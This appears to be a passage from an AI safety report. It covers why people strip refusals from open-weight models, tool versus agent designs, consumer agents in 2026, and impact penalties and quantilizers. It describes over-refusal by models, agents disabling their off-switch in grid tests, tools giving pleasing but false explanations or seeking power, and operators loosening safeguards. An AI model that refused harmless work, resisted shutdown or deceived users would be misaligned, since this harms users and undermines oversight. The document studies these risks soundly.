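None of the surveys shows how large these groups are. Lin and colleagues identified 1,390 models, or 12%, built for coding, medical or security work. They think developers made them because ordinary models often refuse questions on these sensitive subjects. This group is therefore the most likely to reflect false blocks, although it also includes the models for offensive hacking. The largest category, general uncensored content, could include models built for every motive.

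Censorship was a fairly minor topic on r/LocalLLaMA. In the discussions about why people use open models, Lee and colleagues marked 34 remarks as being about censorship and 42 about role-play, compared with 284 about tinkering, 144 about cost and 129 about privacy. The researchers chose the discussions for their relevance to openness and adoption, so they are not a representative sample of the forum. The counts also cover users of all kinds of open-weight models, and those who seek out uncensored ones may care much more about refusals. Still, the study suggests that most members of the forum would run models at home even if commercial models never refused a harmless request.

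A better survey would ask people who use uncensored models which refusals led them to switch. Independent judges could then read the refused requests, without knowing who had sent them, and decide how many were harmless. People with criminal purposes would be unlikely to answer honestly, so the survey would probably overstate the share of refused requests that were harmless.

### Whether stricter models attract more stripping

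If over-refusal drives people to remove refusals from models, the models that refuse the most harmless requests should have the most uncensored versions relative to their popularity. None of the three surveys tested this, because none measured how often each model family refuses harmless requests.

The many uncensored versions of Meta's Llama models may reflect the models' popularity as well as their overcaution. Sokhansanj counted 4,386 of these versions, about half of all the repositories he found. Llama 2 was notorious for refusing harmless questions, as the XSTest results showed, but Llama was also one of the most widely used families. Lin and colleagues suggest that people built on it because it performed well and had a fairly permissive licence.

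Qwen's share of new uncensored models rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. This rise also has simpler explanations. 10a Labs thinks people target Qwen mainly because it is widely used. Sokhansanj adds that Qwen models work well in many languages and have good documentation, which makes them easier to modify.

Some producers don't seem to choose models by how they behave. 10a Labs reports that one account published uncensored versions from 72 base-model families in 79 days, and the person behind it is unlikely to have been frustrated with every one of them. The sudden rise in late 2025 also came after a tool made it easier to remove refusals, and there is no sign that models had just become stricter. Over-refusal could still have contributed, since an easier method may let people act on a frustration they have had for years.

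A proper comparison would start by adjusting for each model family's popularity. Suppose one family has 400 uncensored versions and another has 100, but the first also has eight times as many ordinary modified versions, such as those that add a language. Relative to those ordinary versions, people remove refusals from the second family twice as often.

Researchers could then estimate the effect of refusals with a model such as

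U = D · exp(a + b·F + c·H)

Here U is the expected number of original uncensored versions, D the number of ordinary modified versions, F the share of harmless requests the original model refuses and H the share of harmful requests it refuses. The constant a sets the overall rate of stripping. If b were clearly positive, refusing more harmless requests would be associated with more stripping. If c were positive but b close to zero, the demand for uncensored versions would come mainly from people who want what the model is right to refuse. U should exclude repackaged copies because three accounts made 52% of them, and those accounts' habits would dominate the result.

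The comparison would also need to allow for each model's size, licence, release date and how easy it is to strip. F and H would be hard to separate because OR-Bench found that they tend to rise together. An annoying model might also attract fewer ordinary modifications, which would lower D and make stripping look more common even if people did it no more often.

A natural experiment could avoid some of these problems. If a developer released two versions of the same model that differed mainly in how often they refused harmless requests, researchers could see which version people removed refusals from more often. They would need many such pairs, because one popular producer of modified models could easily decide the result for a single pair.

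### Reducing false blocks

Developers could try to reduce the demand for uncensored models by making ordinary ones refuse fewer harmless requests. Members of r/LocalLLaMA have asked Google to do this by relaxing the overly strict filters in its open-weight Gemma models. Sokhansanj goes further and suggests models that adapt to the values of a community or an individual, so that people don't feel they need a fully uncensored one. Such a model might help adults write erotica but still refuse to help with fraud.

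Nobody has yet shown that either approach reduces stripping, and any effect would be limited. If a fifth of users came to uncensored models because of false blocks, eliminating every false block would reduce the number of users by at most a fifth. A more helpful model is worth having anyway, but its developer shouldn't expect the uncensored versions to disappear.

### Making refusals harder to remove

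Researchers have also tried to train tamper-resistant models, whose safeguards people can't easily undo. One approach aims to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge and resist relearning it. Another changes how the model represents harmful ideas internally. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review for governments, found that a skilled person can often reverse both with fairly little further training, and concluded that the technical safeguards for open-weight models "remain immature".

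Tamper resistance could still be useful if it made removing refusals slow and expensive, because fewer people would try. But as the earlier calculation shows, one success is enough to make an uncensored version available to everyone. Locks on machine guards are different, because breaking one leaves the other machines protected.

Filtering the training data is more promising. The developer removes material on a subject such as biological weapons before training, so the model learns much less about it. Removing the model's refusals then gives a user access to very little. Bengio and colleagues report evidence that filtering protects open-weight models more robustly than the other methods. It seems to work better against complicated harms, such as help with developing a weapon, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

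Filtering also has drawbacks. Training sets are so large that developers can't be sure they have removed everything dangerous. Some knowledge is too useful to remove, such as how to write good code, which helps with both defence and attack. Removing dangerous biology deprives legitimate virologists of it as much as would-be attackers. Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's biology safeguards after launch, but the developer of a filtered model can't restore missing knowledge by changing a threshold. It would have to train the model further on the material it left out.

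Filtering therefore makes most sense for a narrow range of very dangerous subjects that few people need. It would do little to prevent most of the uses Lin and colleagues list, such as role-play and fiction, but those are much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Rules for hosting sites

Websites that host models could refuse to carry uncensored ones. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face acted mainly when users reported a model, and that only 16.5% of the uncensored models they identified carried the site's warning that a model is not suitable for all audiences. They recommend that hosting sites check uploads before anyone reports them.

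The best targets may be the accounts that repackage models. Three accounts made more than half of the compressed copies, so stopping those three would affect far more of the supply than deleting originals one at a time. Applications also depend heavily on a few convenient sources. 10a Labs found that 30% of those on GitHub used a single family of uncensored models, mainly because people could install it with one command. Making the models less convenient could therefore deter casual users, even if determined ones still found them.

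No study has measured whether such rules reduce the use of uncensored models, and there are reasons to expect only a limited effect. Other people could take over the repackaging, since much of the work is automated. The tool developer interviewed by NPR is already working to keep his tool available if the main sites ban uncensored models. Members of r/LocalLLaMA predicted that restrictions would push people towards less trustworthy sources, where downloads might contain malware. A ban would also affect security researchers and novelists unless the site could tell them apart from criminals. A hosting site could verify users' identities before letting them download a model, much as Anthropic does for its less restricted models, but it could not stop a verified user from passing the file on.

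## The pressure to turn tools into agents

Even an uncensored chat model only writes text, and someone has to act on that text before it affects anything else. Some researchers have proposed relying on this as a safeguard for very capable AI, with the system only giving advice and a person deciding whether to follow it. An operator could remove this safeguard by letting the system act directly.

### Tool AI

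Holden Karnofsky made a well-known case for designing AI as a tool in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute. The institute worked on making future superhuman AI safe, and it assumed that such an AI would be an agent, a system that acts to achieve a goal. Karnofsky thought it could instead be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver can take it or ask for another.

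In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool describes it to the user along with its likely consequences. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the action. Karnofsky was not highly confident that they could always separate the two, but he pointed out that nearly all existing software could run as a tool.

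Some people told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power or beat rival teams. He replied that anyone that reckless would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He also expected some loosening of human review. If a tool needed more data, its developers could let it collect data with less review once particular steps had proved reliable. With coding agents, a long run of approvals has turned out to be poor evidence that a step is reliable.

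Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied within months that advice is less safe than it sounds. Nobody can fully check a plan much cleverer than their own. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a search through billions of move sequences. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, scientists might be unable to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. The designers would have to program the tool to give explanations people could understand. If they scored it on how pleased users were with the result, it could learn to give pleasing but false explanations.

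Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally ends up as a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mixture without anyone's approval. People mostly notice the programs that require their approval, so such programs seem more typical than they are. He admitted that he had not worked out precisely how much safety a person adds by approving a suggestion. In Anthropic's later test of one kind of approval for coding agents, people let most of the dangerous commands through.

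*Tools versus agents* describes a subtler problem. A tool that ranks plans by how well they work may favour those that keep people coming back to it for more advice, because a plan usually works better if the AI that made it also oversees it.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared tools with three other designs in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

| Design | What it does | When a person decides |
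|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Before acting on each answer |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | Before each command |
| Sovereign | Pursues long-range aims on its own | Before launching it |
| Tool | Works like ordinary software, without goals of its own | Usually throughout |

A coding agent that finishes a task and waits for another is roughly what Bostrom calls a genie. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to his book, he thought the line between genies and sovereigns was fine, and that each design could more or less imitate the others. The safest design is therefore less obvious than it seems. An oracle that answers "what should I do next?" all day, for a user who always obeys, has much the same effect as an agent.

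Bostrom suspected that the safety of tools might be an illusion. To solve hard problems, a tool would need a powerful search process, which might find a plan that begins by acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt it. In that case, he thought it would be better to build an agent openly, so that the programmers could see which criteria determined its behaviour.

A genie or sovereign could also show a preview of its plan, but *Superintelligence 15* explains that this helps only if the AI knows which parts might bother the user. An AI that misunderstands what the user values may leave out the detail that would have made them refuse. The guide also points out that the burden of oversight depends on how often the AI needs it. Checking in once a day would be little trouble, but approving every internal decision could make the system extremely slow.

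### The economic argument

In 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AI would not last, because agents would beat it in the market. People want results more than advice. A driver who asks for directions, for example, would rather be at the destination already. This is clearly true of chores, although people may want to make some decisions themselves, such as which medical treatment to have.

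A person who approves each step also slows the work down. If the person accounts for a fraction h of the time and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a person accounts for a fraction h of a system's delay, a faster machine can speed up the whole system by a factor of at most 1/h. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so the system can never run more than twice as fast.

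The incentive to remove the human reviewer also grows as the agent gets faster. Suppose an agent takes 60 minutes to do a task and a person takes five minutes to review it. Removing the review saves 8% of the time. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the task takes six minutes and the review still takes five, so removing the review saves 45%.

The formula assumes the work must wait for the person, but an agent can often start another task in the meantime. Speed also matters far more in some fields than in others. An extra hour of review is ruinous for a trading firm but makes almost no difference to a drug trial that lasts years. Even in trading, removing people is risky. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost heavily when its software malfunctioned, and says that firms with few people involved can struggle to step in before losses mount.

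He then argues that people eventually make the results worse. In advanced chess, a human and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong move. But chess has a fixed goal that is programmed into the computer. In most other work, the person also supplies the goal, so removing them removes information that the system cannot get elsewhere.

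Gwern also suggests that airline pilots may no longer make flights safer, since human error now causes most accidents. This is weaker evidence, because accident statistics don't count the crashes that pilots prevented.

Competition adds to the pressure. Gwern reports that the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that there were signs that operational demands were leading those pilots to approve decisions without properly reviewing them. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that learned which recommendations had better long-term results. The lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. It shows that a system that pursues a goal can be more valuable, but not that removing a human check adds value, because the old system had no human approver slowing it down.

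Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of disaster could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. His economic argument for this pressure is convincing, especially for fast, repetitive work with a clear goal. It is less informative about how much autonomy people will want for other kinds of work.

### The technical argument

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, so a tool would give worse advice as well as being slower. He begins with a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The logic is sound, but the two could still be equally good. The proof also assumes, as he acknowledges, that the agent has had enough training to learn when acting doesn't help.

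He also argues that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether the material survives one temperature. If the system tests random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests to get within a degree. If it chooses each temperature, it can try 500 degrees, then 250 or 750, and halve the range each time, so ten tests are enough. For some simple problems like this one, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

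Gwern finds similar gains in every part of an AI system. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, which examples to train on, or how long to work on a hard question. A program can design another network's structure. A system can also learn by trying things. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. A robot arm trained only on records of random movements might never encounter a successful grip.

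He concedes that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. A more serious problem for the argument is that most of these choices don't directly affect the outside world. A network that selects which photos to study doesn't need access to anyone's email. AlphaGo played against itself inside a computer and could then have suggested moves to a human player. A developer could similarly train a system to act in a simulation, then use it only for advice. This would keep much of the technical advantage, although Bostrom's worry about what a powerful search might find would still apply.

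Language models complicate the argument further because they learned a great deal by predicting existing text that they had not chosen, which suggests that a system can become very capable without acting. But Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, could imitate agents after learning only from text. An operator can also turn a language model from a tool into an agent by connecting it to something like a shell, so the restriction that keeps it a tool is easy to remove.

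### Services and a Scientist AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that progress in AI does not depend on general agents. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform some task, with some of them developing new services. Some of the systems would be agents, but no single agent would run the whole collection. He argues that AI creates value by providing services, so an all-purpose agent would add no compelling value.

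Drexler also distinguishes taking part in the work from guiding and monitoring it. People can guide AI research from outside its fastest loop, so oversight need not slow every step. He sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. This fits the behavior of Claude Code's users, who rejected plans far more often than individual actions. Decisions about plans are also much rarer than individual actions, so they take less of a person's time.

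Drexler's predictions have held up unevenly. Developers now sell many services built on a few general models, but these models can also power general agents, which have become popular products. His view of oversight has held up better, since automatic reviewers in coding agents now handle most steps and leave a few decisions to people. Drexler acknowledges that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and that competition may favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

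*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more radical alternative called Scientist AI. The paper describes an agent as having intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. A Scientist AI would have only the intelligence. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would keep no memory between questions. Users could also ask it to answer as if its answer would have no effect on the world, which is meant to prevent predictions that come true only because people believe them.

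Bengio and colleagues suggest that the system could help with research without being an agent, by proposing the most informative experiments for people to carry out. This would recover part of what Gwern says a tool would lose. In the temperature example, a person could easily run the ten tests the system chose. The approach would work much less well for learning that takes millions of attempts, like AlphaGo's, unless the attempts could be simulated.

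Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and countries favours more autonomous systems, and they write that the only solution is global coordination. They hope a Scientist AI would make agreement easier, because countries could get many of the benefits of AI without the most dangerous agents. They explain that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do and feeding the results back in. To prevent this, they rely on technical guardrails, security and law, much as Karnofsky relied on security.

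They also propose using a Scientist AI to check the actions of agents that other people build. It would block any action that was too likely to violate any plausible interpretation of a safety rule. This would have the same drawback as stacking, because each extra interpretation could add false blocks. The paper sets out a research plan and has no measured false-block rate, so it's unclear whether operators would tolerate such a check.

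### Consumer agents in 2026

By autumn 2026, technology companies were offering consumers agents that work through people's own accounts. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots can access emails, logins and calendars, according to Parvez's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that each Dot has its own computer in the cloud. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026).

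Gwern's prediction of competitive pressure looks right. The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse* describes OpenAI responding to agents from SpaceX and Meta. OpenAI launched Dots on September 29. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*, reports that Dots also work in the office chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams, and that people will eventually be able to text them.

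The public is also clearly interested in agents. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced Dots as "the thing you've asked for the most" (Siegler, *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, 2026). But the number of accounts doesn't show how much people let the agents do. Some may only ask Muse questions, and others may want to confirm every purchase.

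Competition also doesn't override every safety concern. TechSpot reports that less than a day before Dots launched, OpenAI delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. Dots launched on the existing GPT-6 Astra.

Microsoft has proposed stricter limits for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the company's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model would have to accept being shut down, and it would have to fail a task rather than work around the rules to finish it.

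The code would still let models act, so it is not a return to tool AI. Models would finish fewer tasks but be easier to control. A company liable for its agents' mistakes may like that tradeoff, while someone whose agent keeps failing at harmless errands may switch to Muse. Customers' reactions are still unknown because Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

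### Demand for autonomy and demand for better checks

People can want an agent to act alone for two different reasons. Some want a task done without them, for example while they sleep, and would want this even if every check were quick and accurate. Others are willing to make a few decisions but are tired of answering uninformative prompts. The quarter of Claude Code sessions that began in bypass mode could come from both groups. Better checks would satisfy only the second group, by removing their reason to bypass the checks, much as a setup mode removes a worker's reason to bypass a machine guard.

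A bad check can make autonomy look attractive, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one action in 1,000 would cause $1,000 of harm. A person who reviews every action and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones, like Anthropic's testers, prevents about 14 cents of harm per action. If each review takes ten seconds and the person's time is worth $60 an hour, a review costs about 17 cents, so the operator saves money by dropping the check. If clearer information raised the catch rate to 90%, each review would prevent 90 cents of harm and be worth keeping.

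But if the agent improved until only one action in 10,000 was harmful, even the better review would cost 17 cents and prevent only 9 cents of harm. The operator would then have a sound reason to send only the riskiest actions to a person. If the harm falls on someone else and the operator doesn't pay for it, the operator has a reason to drop the review much sooner.

Makers of consumer agents could measure the two kinds of demand by randomly giving some users frequent prompts and others a few informative ones, and letting everyone turn the prompts off. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second turned them off, badly designed checks would account for about 30 percentage points of the removals. The remaining 10% would mostly be people who wanted autonomy for its own sake, and better prompts would be unlikely to change their minds.

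## Lowering an agent's caution penalty until it acts

Some researchers have tried to make agents safe by building caution into their goals. The agent earns points for doing its task and loses points for its side effects on the rest of the world. If the penalty is too strong, the agent does nothing, so the operator weakens the penalty until the agent does something useful. This loosening is part of the intended procedure, whereas in most of the earlier cases people weakened a safeguard because it got in their way.

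### A dial that starts at maximum caution

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe an AI that picks whatever action gives the highest value of

U = u − λR

Here u is the action's usefulness for the task, R is a penalty for its impact on the world, and λ is the weight of the penalty (μ in the paper). R measures how much the world is likely to differ from one in which the AI was never switched on. One version tracks millions or even billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly gain much power without changing some of them.

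The obvious way to set λ is to start with a value so large that the AI does nothing, then reduce it gradually until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein write that this "does not seem especially safe". Nobody knows the right value of λ or how fast to approach it. An operator could take a million steps during which the AI does nothing, and the next step could skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous.

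They consider a more basic failure to be that some tasks may have no safe range of λ. News that the AI had done anything at all might affect economic policy or the future of AI development. The AI could predict this, so even a modest action would count as a large impact. It would then either do nothing or have a large impact, whatever the value of λ.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure side effects differently. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. The penalty for an action is the total change in the agent's ability to achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing:

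penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could expect for extra goal i after taking the action. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves vases, so the penalty is large. Gains in ability add to the penalty just as losses do, because otherwise the agent could avoid being shut down without being penalized. The agent's score is its reward for the task minus λ times a rescaled version of this penalty.

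Turner and colleagues are more optimistic about adjusting the penalty weight, λ. They suggest that designers can reduce the risk of deploying an insufficiently cautious agent by lowering λ until the agent works effectively. They tested different values in small grid worlds where an agent had 20 moves to complete a task. In one, it had to reach a goal without pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. At small values of λ, it began to push the crate into the corner. Above λ = 1, it never reached the goal. Reaching the goal earned one point but also ended the episode, which incurred a penalty of λ because the agent could no longer pursue any of its extra goals. The net score was therefore 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

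Another grid tested whether the agent would disable its own off-switch. The simplest version left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, so lowering λ far enough for it to reach goals in the other grids would also have made it disable the switch. This version compared each action with a single step of inaction. Because the shutdown came later, the comparison showed little effect from disabling the switch. A version that planned nine steps ahead left the switch alone at λ = 0.67 and also passed the other four tests. A better measure of side effects had solved a problem that adjusting λ could not. But the grids were tiny, and the researchers knew in advance which side effect to look for.

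### Picking at random from the best actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different design, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by likelihood. It ranks them by expected usefulness and picks one at random from the top fraction q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten one. A random apple is very likely fine, while someone who optimised as hard as possible might end up choosing only among bad ones.

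Lowering the fraction q, like lowering λ, makes the agent more useful but riskier. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor proved that choosing from the top 10% has an expected harm at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. If one in a million ordinary actions is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a disastrous one each time it chooses. At q = 0.01%, the limit is 1 in 100.

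This limit rises steadily as q falls, so an operator can see how much risk each reduction in q might add, which the λ dial does not show. But the operator has to know how risky the base distribution is. The limit also applies only to a single choice, so if a disaster takes two particular actions in a row, choosing each from the top 10% can make it 100 times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers perform poorly when they make repeated decisions.

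There is little guidance on choosing q. *Explained Simply Quantilizers* leaves it to the operator's tolerance for risk, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open the question of when an agent could adapt a similar threshold by itself. In a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, an author wrote that how to train a quantilizer at all is also an open problem.

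Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, varied q in three simulated tasks where the score did not fully capture what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward, but its score depended on how far it leaned forward. An agent trained only to maximise the score leaned over and fell. The quantilizers copied the highest-scoring human demonstrations, with q from 50% to 1%.

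The quantilizers beat the pure maximiser in all three tasks, but beat an agent that copied all the demonstrations in only one. In that task, which involved hopping, the quantilizer with q = 1% did much better than the copying agent, while larger fractions hardly helped. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than the copying agent. One of these was a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The poor result there may be partly because there were only 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was about four, compared with about 38 demonstrations in the hopping task.

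### An illustration with two layers

The λ procedure can go wrong when developers stack caution layers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent can do nothing, follow a careful plan or follow a reckless one. It picks the option with the highest score, which is usefulness minus λ times the penalty. Doing nothing scores 0. The careful plan has a usefulness of 10 and a penalty of 5, and the reckless plan has a usefulness of 60 and a penalty of 40.

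The careful plan beats doing nothing when 10 − 5λ is above 0, so λ must be below 2. The reckless plan beats the careful one when 60 − 40λ exceeds 10 − 5λ, so λ must be below about 1.43. An operator who lowers λ slowly will therefore reach the careful plan first and can stop there.

Now add a second layer that increases the penalty of any action by 5. The penalties become 10 and 45.

| λ | First layer: careful | First layer: reckless | Agent's choice | Both layers: careful | Both layers: reckless | Agent's choice |
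|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | −1 | −28 | Nothing | −12 | −39 | Nothing |
| 1.7 | 1.5 | −8 | Careful | −7 | −16.5 | Nothing |
| 1.4 | 3 | 4 | Reckless | −4 | −3 | Nothing |
| 1.3 | 3.5 | 8 | Reckless | −3 | 1.5 | Reckless |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 24 | Reckless | 1 | 19.5 | Reckless |

With both layers, the reckless plan beats doing nothing once λ falls below about 1.33. The careful plan beats doing nothing only when λ is below 1, where the reckless plan already scores more than 15, so the agent never chooses the careful plan.

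A plan beats doing nothing when λ is less than the plan's usefulness divided by its penalty. As λ is lowered, the first plan to beat doing nothing is the one with the most usefulness per unit of penalty, which may not be the safest. The second layer doubles the careful plan's penalty, halving its ratio from 2 to 1. It raises the reckless plan's penalty by only an eighth, so that plan's ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.33. Adding the same amount to both penalties would put the reckless plan first whenever that amount is above 2.

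The danger comes from lowering λ to recover the work lost to the extra layer. At a fixed λ, the layer does not make the agent reckless. At λ = 1.7, for example, it only replaces the careful plan with inaction.

The example depends on several assumptions. The second layer treats all actions alike, as a permission prompt before every command roughly does, and one λ controls both layers. If the second layer had added more than 20 to the reckless plan's penalty, the agent would still have chosen the careful plan first. The agent also has only two plans. It would choose a third, moderate plan with a usefulness of 20 and a penalty of 9 before the reckless one, even with both layers. The operator judges λ only by whether the agent acts, and lets it carry out the first plan it chooses.

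### Possible remedies

Lowering λ in small steps helps only if there is a safe range to find. With one layer, the range is about 0.57 wide, so steps smaller than that cannot skip it, but a single step from 2.2 to 1.2 would. With both layers, steps of any size lead to the reckless plan. Small steps also take longer, and an operator under competitive pressure to give agents more autonomy may not want to wait.

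Inspecting each plan before the agent carries it out would catch the reckless plan, provided the inspector recognised the danger. The operator would also have to exclude the reckless plan from the agent's options, or the agent would keep proposing it at every lower λ. With that plan excluded, the agent would propose the careful one once λ fell below 1. Inspection is much weaker protection if the plan is too complicated to check or the inspector is tired of checking.

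Adjusting the layers separately works better in the example. If the operator keeps the first layer's weight at 1.7 and lowers only the second's, the careful plan appears once the second weight falls below 0.3, and the reckless plan never appears. Lowering the first weight instead, with the second fixed at 1, brings the problem back, because the reckless plan appears at about 1.38. The operator therefore has to know which layer better distinguishes dangerous plans from safe ones, and loosen the other.

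Designers can also cap u, the measure of usefulness. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend a maximum that the AI can come close to without much difficulty, so that a huge gain can't outweigh a large penalty. With a cap of 10 in the example, the reckless plan would score no higher on u than the careful one and would lose to it at every positive λ, even with both layers. They also suggest exempting one specific effect from the penalty, such as the content of a message the AI sends. This allows useful work without lowering λ for everything else, but the message could still be dangerous.

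Recent experiments suggest that better-targeted penalties can avoid some of the loss of useful work. In *RLVP* (2026), penalties for specific, checkable actions cut destructive actions to a sixth of their level under training that rewarded only results, and the agent issued more productive commands. One of the paper's design rules is to pair each penalty with a reward for the safe alternative. A general penalty for side effects led to a greater loss of useful work in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), where language-model agents could do each other favours that might damage an absent team's work. The penalty cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also lowered the rate at which agents did favours from 77.5% to 70.5%.

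### Adjusting λ automatically

The original version of attainable utility preservation has no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target, as Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out. Their system adjusts it after every action:

new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

The loss is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a safe one, α is the rate of bad outcomes the operator will accept, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, each safe action lowers λ by 0.005 and each bad one raises it by 0.095. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, the long-run rate of bad outcomes settles at or below α.

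Overman and Bayati compared this adaptive λ with a fixed λ of 0.2 in a simulated grid where an agent had to avoid harming animals, which were common in summer and scarce in winter. In summer, the adaptive agent did less harm (61 against 88) and spent less time waiting. In winter, the fixed agent did less harm (19 against 55), but it stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 cells, compared with the adaptive agent's 36. Overman and Bayati think the additional exploration justifies the extra winter harm. Over the two seasons, the adaptive agent did slightly more harm (116 against 107). These figures come from single runs of 70 steps, so they illustrate the difference in behaviour but are weak evidence about safety.

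Overman and Bayati also tested a setup close to stacking. Their penalty adds up the concerns of several automated overseers, so it grows with the number of overseers, and the system lowers λ to compensate. In a coding test with one to ten overseers, the rate of bad outcomes stayed within about two percentage points of the target. This is more reassuring than the two-layer example, probably because the overseers judged each piece of work individually and the system responded to bad outcomes rather than to inactivity.

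It would not fix the problem in the example, though. With both layers, λ would drift down to 1.33, the agent would carry out the reckless plan once, and λ would jump back up. The agent would then do nothing for about 19 steps before repeating the plan. It would meet the 5% target without doing any careful work. The method also has to observe bad outcomes to learn from them, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

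### Corrigibility and the operator

Research on *corrigibility*, an agent's acceptance of correction and shutdown, is mainly about how the agent behaves when people try to correct it, as in Turner and colleagues' off-switch test. It does not appear to cover operators who loosen several safeguards because the combination blocks too much. Armstrong and Levinstein describe something similar, but their method adjusts only one penalty.

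*Four Ways an Impact Measure Could Help Alignment* suggests phasing out the penalty as the AI gathers evidence about what people want. The operator would then lower λ because of that evidence, not because the agent was idle, but would still need a way to tell whether the evidence was good enough.

Researchers could test the two-layer problem in Turner and colleagues' grids by adding a fixed penalty for every move, lowering λ until the agent reached its goal, and counting the side effects. If the careful route took more moves than the reckless one, it would incur a larger total per-move penalty, and the problem could be worse than in the example.

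## When more caution makes the whole less safe

In the example with two penalties, adding caution made the agent reckless only because the operator then weakened both penalties so that the agent would do some work. The other cases also depend on how people respond to a safeguard. The table compares them by who removed or loosened the safeguard, who bore the risk, whether anyone could restore it, and whether the evidence shows that excess caution was the reason.

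| Safeguard | Who removed or loosened it | Who bore the risk | Reversible? | Was excess caution the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude warning at Guam | The FAA | Passengers and crews | Yes, in 17 days after the crash | Yes, nuisance alerts |
| Hospital monitor alarms | Nurses and other staff | Patients | Yes, if someone notices | Often, but unproven in the best-documented death |
| Panel protection on the Deepwater Horizon | The rig's crew | The same crew | Yes | Yes, needless shutdowns |
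| Machine guards | Workers, while managers tolerated it | Mostly the same workers | Yes | Mostly, because guards blocked setup and repairs |
| Seat-belt interlock | Car owners, then Congress | Mostly owners and their passengers | In each car, yes, but the legal ban remains | Largely, though uncomfortable belts also mattered |
| Emergency braking in Uber's test car | Uber | Other road users | Yes, in about nine months | Yes for the delay, no for Volvo's system |
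| Permission prompts | Users | Users and people who rely on their systems | The setting is, but lost data may not be | Partly, as some users want unattended work |
| Fable 5's classifiers | Anthropic | The public | Yes, for every user at once | Yes |
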